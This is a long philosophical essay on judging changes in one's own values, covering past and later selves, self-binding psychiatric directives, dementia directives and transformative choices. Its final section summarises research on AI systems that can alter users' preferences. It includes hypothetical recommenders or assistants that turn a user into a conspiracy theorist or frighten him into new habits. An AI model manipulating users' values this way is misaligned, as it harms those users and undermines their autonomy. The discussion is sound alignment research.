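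Dale Dorsey's *Prudence and past selves* (2018) gives past selves a stronger claim. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* sets out Dorsey's argument. Someone who starts knitting a sweater relies on their future self to finish it, and expects that self to respect the effort already made. Dorsey thinks they can't decently expect this while giving no weight to their own past self's projects. The Russian's wife could tell her husband that if he wants his plans for the estate to survive into his old age, he should help his younger self's plan succeed.

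Kauppinen objects that Dorsey treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate when they cooperate, but as one person when they owe something to themselves. He agrees that the past matters, because what people do now can make their earlier efforts worth more or less. But he thinks the worth of the aim matters too. Someone whom a cult raised to fill a lake with rubbish, and who left halfway through to develop recyclable solar cells, has no good reason to go back and finish filling it. If they had instead abandoned the solar cells to join the cult, they would do better to return to the solar cells. We therefore have to judge the worth of both projects to know which self deserves support.

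### Why the earlier verdict is partial too

Suppose a second young Russian thinks peasants should never own land. He worries that age will make him sentimental, so he signs a document that keeps the estates in the family, and he begs his wife to ignore anything he later says on the peasants' behalf. He is as sincere as the socialist and asks for the same kind of promise. Many people who admire the first wife's loyalty would hope that the second wife breaks her word.

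Both young men judge their future values by their present ones, just as they will later judge their past values by the ones they hold then. An earlier self's objection is therefore weak evidence, for the same reason that a later self's approval is. Suppose earlier selves would object to 85% of changes for the worse and 75% of changes for the better. If the two kinds of change were equally common, an objection would lower the chance that a change was an improvement only from 50% to about 47%.

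Parfit explains why people can't easily correct for this. Someone who believed they were growing wiser, and knew what their wiser self would think, would already have changed their mind. So people who predict a change in their ideals but don't make it now usually expect their later ideals to be mistaken. Sometimes they are right to expect this. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse and worse selections of their own work as they get older. But he sees no general reason to think that people's judgement either declines or improves with age.

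Always deferring to the earlier self would also block every improvement that self had not already accepted. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) makes this objection to resolute choice, the theory that people should adopt the plan that best serves their present preferences and then follow it to the letter. Someone who made a plan for their whole life would never be allowed to act on a new preference, so Anna would still be choosing her dinners by taste and price.

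An earlier self can give better evidence by predicting what will cause the change. The socialist expects wealth to wear down his ideals. If he loses them within a year of inheriting and has no new argument against them, his prediction looks right. His later approval would then be weak evidence of improvement, since wealth would probably have changed his mind whether or not socialism was a mistake. But if he gives up his ideals after watching a peasant commune fail for ten years, the cause he predicted doesn't explain the change, and we should listen to what he learned.

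### Passing impulses and lasting changes

Besides his work on sour grapes, Elster wrote the best-known study of how people deliberately restrain their later selves, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. Elster calls such an arrangement precommitment. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he lists several reasons for precommitment, including resisting a passion and, separately, preventing a change in one's preferences.

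Pettigrew gives a modern example of resisting temptation. At one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. By half past one he will again think that five minutes would have been best. An app that logs him off after five minutes overrides a temporary preference in favour of the one he holds before and afterwards. Ulysses is in the same position, because once his ship has passed the island he will be glad that his crew ignored him.

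The Russian does not expect to return to socialism, so he can't expect a third judgment to settle the disagreement between his younger and middle-aged selves. That makes it much harder to justify binding the middle-aged one. For lasting changes like his, Pettigrew favours deciding by a weighted average of what one's past, present and future selves value. But even a passing impulse can be an improvement. A miser who feels generous every Christmas could lock up his money each December and be glad in January that he did, even if the generous impulse was an improvement.

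### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person with severe mental illness asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, recruited by the charity Bipolar UK in 2017. Of these, 77% thought such a directive was a good idea and 10% did not. Among those who explained their answer, 89% of supporters said that illness distorted their thinking, and 40% of opponents said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

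The survey probably overstates support. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. But some supporters had experienced compulsion themselves. Of those who gave reasons, 36% had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents. Gergel and colleagues think these answers challenge the United Nations committee on disability rights, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

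*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published case report of someone using such a directive. "Jessica", a mother in her fifties, knew that when she was manic she would stop taking a drug she needed, because it made her gain weight. She wanted early treatment so that another episode would not make her lose a new job. The form she used prompted her to describe how she thinks, speaks and behaves when she can no longer make decisions about her care. In England and Wales, such a document is a request that professionals should consider but are not bound to follow. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that Jessica's experience supports self-binding, though hers is only one case and she was keen to have it published.

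Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Under the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, which took effect in 2020, a patient draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. The directive specifies when compulsory care should begin, what it may include and how long it may last. An independent doctor must confirm that the patient is competent to make the directive, and a court must authorise the compulsory care when it is needed.

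### The thank-you theory and its tests

Most patients treated against their will have signed no directive. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the American psychiatrist Alan Stone defended compulsory treatment by arguing that patients who recovered would be grateful for it. He called this the thank-you theory. Researchers have since asked patients, and many were not grateful.

In 1999, William Gardner, Charles Lidz and colleagues reported on interviews with 433 psychiatric patients in the United States, held on admission and again several weeks after discharge. Of the patients who had first said that they did not need to be in hospital, 52% later said that they had needed it. But they felt just as coerced as before and their attitude to hospital had not improved, so agreeing that they had needed treatment did not mean approving of the way they got it.

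Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed patients who had been admitted involuntarily to English hospitals. A year later, only 40% of those they interviewed thought the admission had been justified. In a second study, three months after admission, the share who thought it had been right ranged from 46% to 86% across 11 European countries. Gareth Owen and colleagues found 83% approval in a small group of patients who had regained the capacity to decide about treatment within a month. Approval may depend partly on recovery, but the studies asked different patients at different times.

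These mixed results make an individual patient's approval more informative than it would be if nearly everyone approved. Suppose half of all compulsory admissions are justified. If 95% of patients approve, at least 90% of those wrongly detained must approve, even if every rightly detained patient does. A rightly detained patient is then at most 1.11 times as likely to approve as a wrongly detained one. If only 60% of patients approve, as few as 20% of the wrongly detained may do so, and this likelihood ratio could be as high as 5.

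| Patients who approve | Lowest possible approval among the wrongly detained | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible chance that an approved admission was justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.67 | 63% |
| 60% | 20% | 5.00 | 83% |

The true ratio could be much lower than these limits, since approval may depend on things unrelated to whether the admission was justified. Priebe and colleagues found that patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve a year later. Those patients may have received better care, or they may be easier to please.

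Recovered patients also have an advantage over converts in judging how they were changed. Treatment usually aims to restore the values they had before the episode, so they may be judging it by those values rather than by values it gave them.

### Advance directives in dementia

People with dementia rarely recover to say which of their earlier wishes they still endorse. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy with her painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. Suppose she had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

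Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoyment and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so he thought her critical interests still depended on the view she used to hold. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that people who sign such documents often misjudge what life with dementia will be like, and that doctors should protect the patient as they are now. Franklin-Hall quotes her as calling it "nonsense" to claim that matters such as dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

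The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between the two. She argued in 1999 that many patients can still value things after they can no longer see their life as a whole, and that their present values should then guide their care. She later required only that a patient care about something in a sustained way. In her revised view, former values become relevant only when the patient can no longer care in this way.

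Franklin-Hall thinks Jaworska's theory has an odd result. Ms Bell always wanted to keep the family heirlooms for her children, but now, at eighty-five, she happily gives them to neighbours. Because she still cares about pleasing people, her former wish would not count under the theory. If by eighty-eight she can't care about anything, the wish would count again, though nothing about the heirlooms has changed.

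He proposes considering each value separately. If someone can still understand and appreciate why they once held a value, they are answerable for having dropped it, and others should treat the new view as a revision. This applies even to a contented husband who finds his old wish to stay a bachelor alien, because he can still see what attracted him to it. But if dementia has destroyed Ms Bell's ability to understand why the heirlooms mattered, she has not revised her view, and her old wish still counts towards what is good for her, as does her pleasure in giving things away.

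When the earlier and later selves conflict, Franklin-Hall proposes imagining the person as they were just before the illness, observing their present life and sympathising with its concerns. That person then says what they would want if they were about to take the impaired person's place. This partly meets Dresser's worry about the earlier self's ignorance, but relatives have to guess the answer, and their own wishes could easily influence the guess. Franklin-Hall doesn't claim to settle life-and-death cases like Margo's.

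By this standard, the middle-aged Russian has revised his values, since he can still explain why he was a socialist. His old ideals therefore no longer help determine what is good for him. But his younger self may still have been right about what landowners owe to peasants, and the peasants have an interest in the estates whichever self is right.

### Drafting a commitment

People who want to bind their later selves are safer restricting particular acts than requiring continued loyalty to an ideal. The Russian could promise a certain estate to a certain village, and leave his later self free to argue against socialism and manage the rest of his land. A psychiatric directive likewise works better if it describes recognisable behaviour, such as stopping a particular drug, than if it tells doctors to step in whenever the patient is "not herself". Keeping the commitment narrow matters most when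 it involves acts that nobody can undo, because a mistaken earlier self would then do lasting harm.

A commitment that guards against an impulse only has to outlast it, which may take five minutes for social media or some weeks for a manic episode. For a lasting change of values, a commitment that expires unless renewed is better than a permanent one. If the Russian had to renew his document every year, he could drop a commitment he had come to think mistaken. His wife would also learn roughly when his ideals faded, and could ask what else had happened that year.

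The hardest choice is who may release the person from the commitment. If the later self can cancel it at once, it is useless against temptation, but if nobody can cancel it, it may prevent an improvement. Parfit compares the problem to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat, so writing "this can never be waived" does not settle whether the commitment can be waived.

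The Russian left the decision to his wife, who might be much richer if she let him keep the land. He could instead have chosen someone with nothing to gain, and told them to release him only if he asked again after a year and could explain fairly why he had wanted to give the land away and what had changed his mind.

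## Judging a change that the earlier self could not have understood

Parfit's young Russian presumably had some idea of how rich landowners live, but earlier selves often know much less. Someone who has never looked after a child can write down what they think of parenthood, but they may be imagining it wrongly, which would make the note a poor check on what they say ten years later.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent. All your friends, whose lives and views used to be much like yours, have already become vampires. They say that life has a purpose it never had before and that they would never go back, but that they can't really explain it to a mere human.

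The offer to become a vampire is hard to judge for two reasons. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, just as you can't learn the taste of durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, from a description. The bite will also change what you care about. After it, you would judge a vampire's life by a vampire's preferences, which you don't have yet and have no obvious reason to follow.

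Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Before the birth, people can't know what it is like to love that particular child, and that love will change their priorities. So neither self has clear authority to judge the change, because the earlier self lacks the relevant knowledge, and the later self has it but judges by values that came with the experience.

The vampires' testimony is about as good as testimony from converts could be, since they resembled you before the bite and none of them regrets it. But if the bite gives everyone a taste for blood and darkness, they would be equally enthusiastic whether or not vampires live better than people.

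Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, doubts that having once been human makes vampires better placed to compare the two lives. Bailey adored ornate Rococo art as a child and now loves only stark forms. Looking at Fragonard's *The Swing*, Bailey may remember how intense the old admiration was, but can no longer see the picture as beautiful or make sense of having admired it. A vampire might be just as baffled by the memory of enjoying a sunny afternoon. In that case, the later self has lost its understanding of the earlier life while coming to understand the new one.

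### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. People deciding whether to have a child, for example, can know how much they value that discovery even though they can't know in advance how much they will like being a parent.

If someone chooses a change in order to learn what it is like, their later approval has almost no bearing on whether they chose well. A person who became a vampire for this reason has learned what it is like, whether they are delighted or miserable.

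*Choosing to be changed*, a paper on the ethics of such decisions, argues that discovery should often carry little weight. It describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering working in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't imagine what this would be like, but she already values being a doctor and helping people in need, and those values give her a reason to go. They also let her justify the decision to others in a way that curiosity could not. Having this reason makes her later approval easier to judge. If she comes home saying that Syria changed her for the better, a listener can still ask whether her work there helped her patients.

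In *Transformative Choices* (2015), Chang finds it odd to treat having a child as a way of gaining knowledge, and thinks Paul exaggerates the importance of experience in general. Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years, could not have known how seeing would feel before an operation partly restored his sight. But he could consider whether sight would make him less dependent on other people or bring him closer to his family, and Chang thinks such goods mattered more to his choice than the feeling did. In surveys published in 2018, Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli likewise found that people thinking about major decisions gave subjective experience a smaller role than Paul's argument assumes.

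### Relying on people who have been through it

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it is possible to know beforehand what parenthood is like. Harman had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby, and found that loving a child felt much as expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may already have had experiences similar enough to make parenthood less of a revelation. This reply is fair, but it means Paul's argument applies to fewer people, since someone who helped bring up three younger brothers, for example, may also be able to judge parenthood in advance.

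Harman also argues that people can learn the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box, and each reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated. They don't seem deluded, and their lives appear more fulfilling afterwards. Harman thinks you could then know that opening the box was worthwhile without having any idea what was in it. If they had all come away miserable, you could know not to open it.

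The example is persuasive partly because you can see for yourself that the people who opened the box are living better. If you had only their word for it, the box would be much more like the vampire's bite. You could look for similar evidence about the vampires, such as whether they still keep their promises and visit their parents.

In Harman's example, a young mother is glad she decided to have her child because she loves the child, even though she can see that the decision was bad. Parents who infer from this kind of gladness that parenthood improved their lives will mislead anyone who asks them whether it did.

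Harman suggests asking people who approve of their own change for their reasons. Cecile, an imagined woman who can't picture herself as a parent, should discount a friend's approval if the friend says only that she can't imagine life without little Sam. She can put more trust in a friend who explains what she gained, what she gave up and what she would probably have done instead. That friend might add that loving her son doesn't tell her whether she chose well. Harman concludes that Cecile can reasonably rely on such people, although she may still hear too little about postpartum depression or the difficulty of breastfeeding.

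This deals well with attachment but less well with a change of standards. A friend who now thinks evenings at the theatre never mattered much will sincerely consider their loss minor. Cecile can correct for this by asking for facts, such as how often her friend goes out and how much she sleeps, and assessing them herself. But she can't assess gains this way if she doesn't yet know how to value them.

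Cecile might also consult statistics, but the philosopher Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that they are hard to apply to oneself. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply assume that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. When she considers parenthood as a whole, she may not know which of her traits would put her in a group with a different average.

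Paul's other objection is that people who decide by averages give up their own perspective on a deeply personal choice. Pereira's 2025 overview, *Transformative Experiences*, describes a common reply, which is that using other people's reports to predict what you will value is different from adopting their values. The objection also applies only to the person making the choice, so a doctor or a government can use averages to learn how a change usually turns out without being inauthentic.

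### Big decisions and small steps

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem some thirty years before Paul, in *Opting*, an essay in a 1984–85 yearbook. She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small or very large ones. She uses "opting" for big personal decisions that transform a person's beliefs and desires and can't be reversed, where the person recognises both facts. The rejected option stays with them as a standard by which they may go on measuring their life.

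On the usual theory, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given their beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires the person's rationality base. Opting replaces this base with one the person could not foresee, and they can't use the old base to show that the change was worthwhile.

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He would presumably say he had chosen rightly, though the man he used to be would have been appalled. She responds with questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

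Chang thinks ordinary theories of choice can handle this, because people can decide by their present preferences after taking their likely future ones into account. If the man had known that he would enjoy being boring, he might have minded the change less, or he might have minded it more because he dreaded being complacent. He could then choose, but his earlier self's preferences would settle the choice. Pettigrew's weighted average would also count his later self's preferences.

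Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible ones. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic with an offer from abroad can first teach there for a term. This replaces some guesswork with experience while the person still has most of their old values.

Small steps have their own danger, which she calls drifting. People may make a series of decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. Each step can also slightly change the standard by which they judge the next. Suppose a young lawyer agrees to work one weekend a month, gets used to it, and agrees to two. He may approve of every step and still end up with a life he would have refused at the start. He would be more likely to notice if he had first written down what would make him stop, and compared each new step with that note.

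### When a choice creates a reason

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit hold that people are usually transformed by something that follows from their choice, while Chang argues that the choice itself can transform them. Sometimes a person's existing reasons don't settle which option is better, yet the options aren't equally good. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two careers were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer should make law the better option. It usually doesn't, and Chang calls such options "on a par".

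In that situation, Chang thinks, people can put their will behind one option and so give themselves a new reason to pursue it. By committing to music, a person gains a reason to practise and becomes a different sort of person. But a new commitment can't override existing reasons that already settle the matter. For example, a parent can't make it right to buy a child endless harmful toys by committing to satisfy the child's every wish.

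If Chang is right, the musician's later approval can be reasonable without being evidence that music was the better choice. They would have had equally good reason to approve of law if they had committed to it. Their approval doesn't show that the options were on a par either, because people also commit wholeheartedly to careers that suit them badly.

### Aspiring to a value

Agnes Callard objects to treating such changes as leaps into the unknown. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music more than she does. The student often finds symphonies dull, so she can't yet give the reason a music lover would give. But she suspects that she is missing something in the music, and she isn't taking the class merely for the credit.

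Callard calls this gradual effort to acquire a value "aspiration". She calls the student's reasons for it "proleptic", meaning roughly that they anticipate a better reason. Part of such a reason appeals to the student as she is now, and she may promise herself chocolate for staying awake to the end. The other part is the value of the music itself, which she will see clearly only once she becomes the person she hopes to be. The student can act rationally on a proleptic reason while knowing that it is provisional.

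In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people change to serve values they already have. She already valued being a good guest, so she gave up vegetarianism when relatives in Hungary kept cooking meat for her, and she knew what she would gain. Her doctorate in classics was an example of aspiration. She began it with only a vague idea of its value, and she translated and memorised to see that value better.

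In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that raises doubt about whether anyone can acquire a value in this way by their own efforts. If the new value follows from the old ones, the person has only worked out what they were already committed to. If it doesn't, their old values can't explain why they acquired it, so the change seems merely to have happened to them.

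In most theories, the earlier self sets the standard that the later self must meet. Callard's solution is to reverse this. The music student looks up to the person she is trying to become and measures her efforts by that person's standard. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because her present desires explain why she goes to class. The love of music she hasn't yet acquired determines whether her efforts succeed.

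The student's later approval deserves more respect than the vampire's because she had already noticed that her ear was poor and had chosen to defer to a better one. If she comes to love Brahms, she can say that this is what she was looking for, and her earlier self would have little reason to complain.

### Aspiring to something worthless

Suppose Victor suspects there is wisdom in reading tea leaves. At first he sees only wet leaves, but he takes classes, defers to his teacher and keeps practising when he is bored. After three years he sees meaningful shapes in every cup. He says that his early reasons were childish, that he now understands what he was looking for, and that he pities people who see only leaves.

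The music student could say all the same things. If the later self sets the standard, it seems that Victor has succeeded too.

Callard would deny that Victor aspired to anything. According to *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, aspiration is a kind of learning. Someone who sets out to become a gangster can't be aspiring, because there is no value there to learn. In the 2017 essay, she says explicitly that she assumes the changes she discusses are for the better.

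This protects the theory but makes it much less useful for judging approval. We would have to know whether tea-leaf reading is worthwhile before we could tell whether Victor's later self has any authority, and we can't learn that from his satisfaction. Callard wanted to explain how people can rationally acquire new values, so the lack of a test for bad ones is hardly a failure of her account.

Effort may produce some of the satisfaction. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, 63 women volunteered to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, while others had an easier test or none. They then listened to a recording of the group, which the experimenters had made as dull as possible. The women who took the embarrassing test rated the discussion more interesting than the others did. With about 21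 women in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but after three years of classes Victor would have much more effort to justify.

There are other ways to test what Victor's teacher claims. If the leaves reveal the future, Victor should predict it better than chance. The music student may be able to recognise a returning theme, or tell two performances apart without seeing the labels. That would show that she now hears things she used to miss, and hasn't only learned to admire the music. It wouldn't prove that those things are worth hearing, since a gangster also acquires skills that outsiders lack.

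People who gave up a pursuit are also worth asking about its value, because they have less reason to defend the effort they put in. Callard describes her own career in classics as "brief and doomed", but says that she had begun to see its value.

### Parents who say they would choose differently

Parenthood is the standard example in this debate, and several surveys have asked parents whether they regret it. In a 2021 YouGov poll in Britain, 8% said they currently regretted having children, and another 6% said they used to but no longer did. In the same year, the psychologist Konrad Piotrowski reported that about 14% and 11% of parents in two national samples in Poland said they would not have children if they could choose again.

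The questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some parents will hear a question about regret as a question about whether they love their children. The Israeli sociologist Orna Donath interviewed 23 mothers who regretted motherhood, and most of them insisted that they loved their children but hated being mothers. A small sample of volunteers can't show how common this is, but it shows that some people can make the distinction Harman asks for.

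Nine in ten parents don't regret having children, but this doesn't show that parenthood was good for them. Suppose half of all parents would have been better off without children. Even if all of the 10% who have regrets were in that half, 80% of that half would have none, and love for their children would easily explain why.

Surveys of people without children help a little. In 2023 the psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal reported that, among people in Michigan aged 70 and over, those who had never wanted children were no more likely than parents to wish they had lived differently. Both groups seem mostly content with their lives. But most of these people had followed their own inclinations, so the results are weak evidence of how parenthood would turn out for someone who can't decide.

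### Major changes decided by a coin

In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, and tails meant carrying on as before. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and also asked some of their friends and relatives for their impressions.

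Nobody had to follow the coin toss, but people who got heads were more likely to make a change. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2021), Levitt reports that among people with important decisions, those who got heads were happier after six months and more satisfied with their decision than those who got tails. He concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

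The coin toss makes the groups comparable because chance alone decides who gets heads. Comparing people who left their jobs with people who stayed would be misleading, because those who leave may have had worse jobs or better offers. To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt also had to allow for people who ignored the coin. Suppose 50% of those who get heads make a change, compared with 40% of those who get tails, and the heads group is on average 0.2 points happier. If the coin affects happiness only by altering what people do, that gain comes entirely from the 10% who change because of it. Their average gain is therefore 0.2 divided by 0.1, or 2 points. Levitt's estimate for important decisions was about this large on a ten-point scale, with wide uncertainty.

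The estimate applies to people who were undecided enough to consult a coin and willing to be swayed by it. Most of them had probably heard of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books. Many never answered the later surveys. The coin could also have affected people directly. Someone who got heads and stayed in an unhappy relationship might have felt worse for ignoring the result, which would make change look better than it was.

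Even in a perfect experiment, people would still judge the change by the values it gave them, which is the problem of self-ratification. Suppose half the people in a town are chosen at random to become vampires, and six months later they are much happier than the rest. The experiment would show that becoming vampires made them happier, but not that they had become better judges of how to live or that their neighbours should follow them. This problem matters less for leaving a job than for joining a religious order, because most people who leave a job still want roughly what they wanted before.

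Researchers still know little about how people make such decisions outside the laboratory. Psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger, quoted by Neuroscience News, says her field relies on simplified tasks that are nothing like the decisions that change people's lives. In 2025, she and her colleagues proposed using language-processing software to analyse what people write about real life-changing decisions. Accounts written before the decision would be especially valuable because they don't depend on memory.

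## Requiring the approval of both the earlier and the later self

The earlier self may not understand a change, and the later self judges it by values the change produced. One remedy is a two-sided test, under which a change is acceptable only if both selves approve of it. Callard's music student hoped to love Brahms, so she passes if she comes to love his music. Father Simon later praised his interrogators, but he fails because he resisted them at first.

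Approval from both selves is better evidence than later approval alone, but few changes receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all changes are for the better and half are for the worse. Earlier selves approve of 25% of changes for the better and 15% of changes for the worse, while later selves approve of 95% and 90%. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, approval from both raises the chance that a change was an improvement from 50% to about 64%. But requiring both approvals would rule out about 76% of improvements.

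### A veto for every possible self

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a computer science paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), compares eight rules for acting on behalf of someone whose values may change. The researchers want to know which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when it can also alter them.

In one of their examples, Bob uses a system that recommends content. At each step the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which keeps or restores his original values. Under his original values, Bob scores each step of inaction at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. Under his acquired values, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. Both sets of values cover all circumstances, so the original Bob would not want to see conspiracy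 theories even if he came to believe them.

The table applies four of the rules to ten steps, with totals worked out from these scores.

| Rule | Total for ten steps of inaction | Total for ten steps of conspiracy theories | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each step by the values Bob holds at the time | 100 | 800 | Convert Bob |
| Score every step by his final values | 100 | 1,000 | Convert Bob |
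| Score every step by his initial values | 100 | −1,000 | Do nothing |
| Require every possible Bob to like the plan at least as much as inaction | – | The original Bob objects | Do nothing |

If the system scores each step by the values Bob has at that step, converting him loses 100 points at the first step, because he still has his original values, and gains 100 at each later step. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and inaction scores 20, so the system should leave him alone. Over three steps, conversion scores 100 and inaction scores 30, so the system should convert him. The further ahead the system plans, the more this rule favors conversion.

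Scoring by Bob's final values favours conversion even when there is only one step, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. This decision rule builds in self-ratification, since the system creates the person who will judge it, and that person gives the step 100.

Scoring by the initial values protects Bob only because he started out with values most of us prefer. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's remarks about wanting to be a poet into a case about Derek, who has this wish even if poetry will not make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it. The assistant would keep encouraging him indefinitely, because it considers only his initial values.

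The fourth rule extends the two-sided test to every self the person could become and gives each one a veto. If several plans pass, the system must choose one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, since the original Bob objects to even one step of conspiracy theories. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether one self's −100 matters as much as another's 100, because each self only compares two plans by its own standards.

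Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the veto often permits only inaction. A single firm objection can block a plan, and a person who could change in many ways has many possible selves who might object. Inaction needs nobody's approval, so only the original Bob's objection has any effect, even though the conspiracy theorist gives inaction −100 a step, the same score the original Bob gives to conspiracy theories.

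The result therefore depends on what counts as inaction, which may not be obvious. In another example, a system can show people either clickbait or ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues treat showing the news as inaction, but call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Individuals face the same difficulty. A woman who turns down a job abroad at twenty-five will have different values at forty, because staying at home will change her too. If she treats staying as the default, she gives her earlier self a veto over the changes that would come from leaving but not over those that come from staying.

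### The same scores with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores each nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

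Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. The veto rules out nudging Diana off the couch, and scoring by final values favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

One objection is that the scores are unrealistic, since a tired woman surely minds a nudge less than Bob minds losing his grip on reality. Carroll and colleagues answer that a system has to learn these scores from what people say and do, which reflects their moods and mistakes as well as their values. It could easily give both cases similar scores. They also concede that Diana's case is debatable, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

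People who treat the two cases differently rely on information that is not in the scores. They may think that exercise is good for Diana whether or not she approves of it, or that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs. These are reasons to think one change is better than the other, but they don't depend on either self's approval.

The veto can also let a doubtful change through. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. In the model, every possible Charlie prefers this to the assistant doing nothing. The original Charlie gets the amount of water he wanted, and the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. But the original Charlie scored his old life at −1, while the anxious Charlie scores his new one at −5.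 If those scores are comparable, all of Charlie's selves approve a change that leaves him less content. Carroll and colleagues list the result as hard to assess.

### Averaging the verdicts

Pettigrew (2018) would let the values of one self outweigh those of another. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he describes struggling for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, but he had watched other people come to value time with their children more. He did not know whether to decide by his current values or by those he might acquire.

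His answer treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision. Each self gives every outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. Each self also has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an outcome is the sum of the selves' utilities, each multiplied by that self's weight. If the person is unsure what will happen, they average the values of the possible outcomes according to how likely they now think each one is.

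Pettigrew averages the values of a person's different selves but not their beliefs. If I know what my later self will believe about the weather, and that self will have better evidence, I can change my forecast now. My present beliefs can therefore take account of my other selves' beliefs. Values are different, because a self whose values I ignored would have a complaint even if I knew exactly what those values were.

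Suppose a woman rates childlessness 8 and parenthood 3. If she has a child, her later self will rate childlessness 2 and parenthood 9.

| Weight of earlier self | Weight of later self | Childlessness | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

If her earlier and later selves get equal weight, she should have the child, but not if her earlier self's weight exceeds about 0.58. Under the two-sided test, her earlier self's disapproval would have been enough to rule out parenthood.

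This example overlooks the fact that the later self who rates childlessness at 2 will exist only if the woman becomes a parent. If she does not, her later self may still rate childlessness at 8. Pettigrew's own rule accounts for this by scoring each outcome with the ratings of the selves who would exist if it came about. In that case childlessness scores 8 whatever the weights, and parenthood wins only if the earlier self's weight is below about 0.17. The result can therefore depend more on whether we count a self's rating of a life it would never lead than on a modest change in the weights.

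The example also assumes that she knows how parenthood will change her. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance she will come to rate it 9 and a 40% chance she will still rate it 3. Her later self's expected rating is then 6.6. Since this is less than 8, Pettigrew's rule favours childlessness whatever weight she gives her earlier self. As Paul argues, someone who has never been a parent may have trouble estimating any of these numbers.

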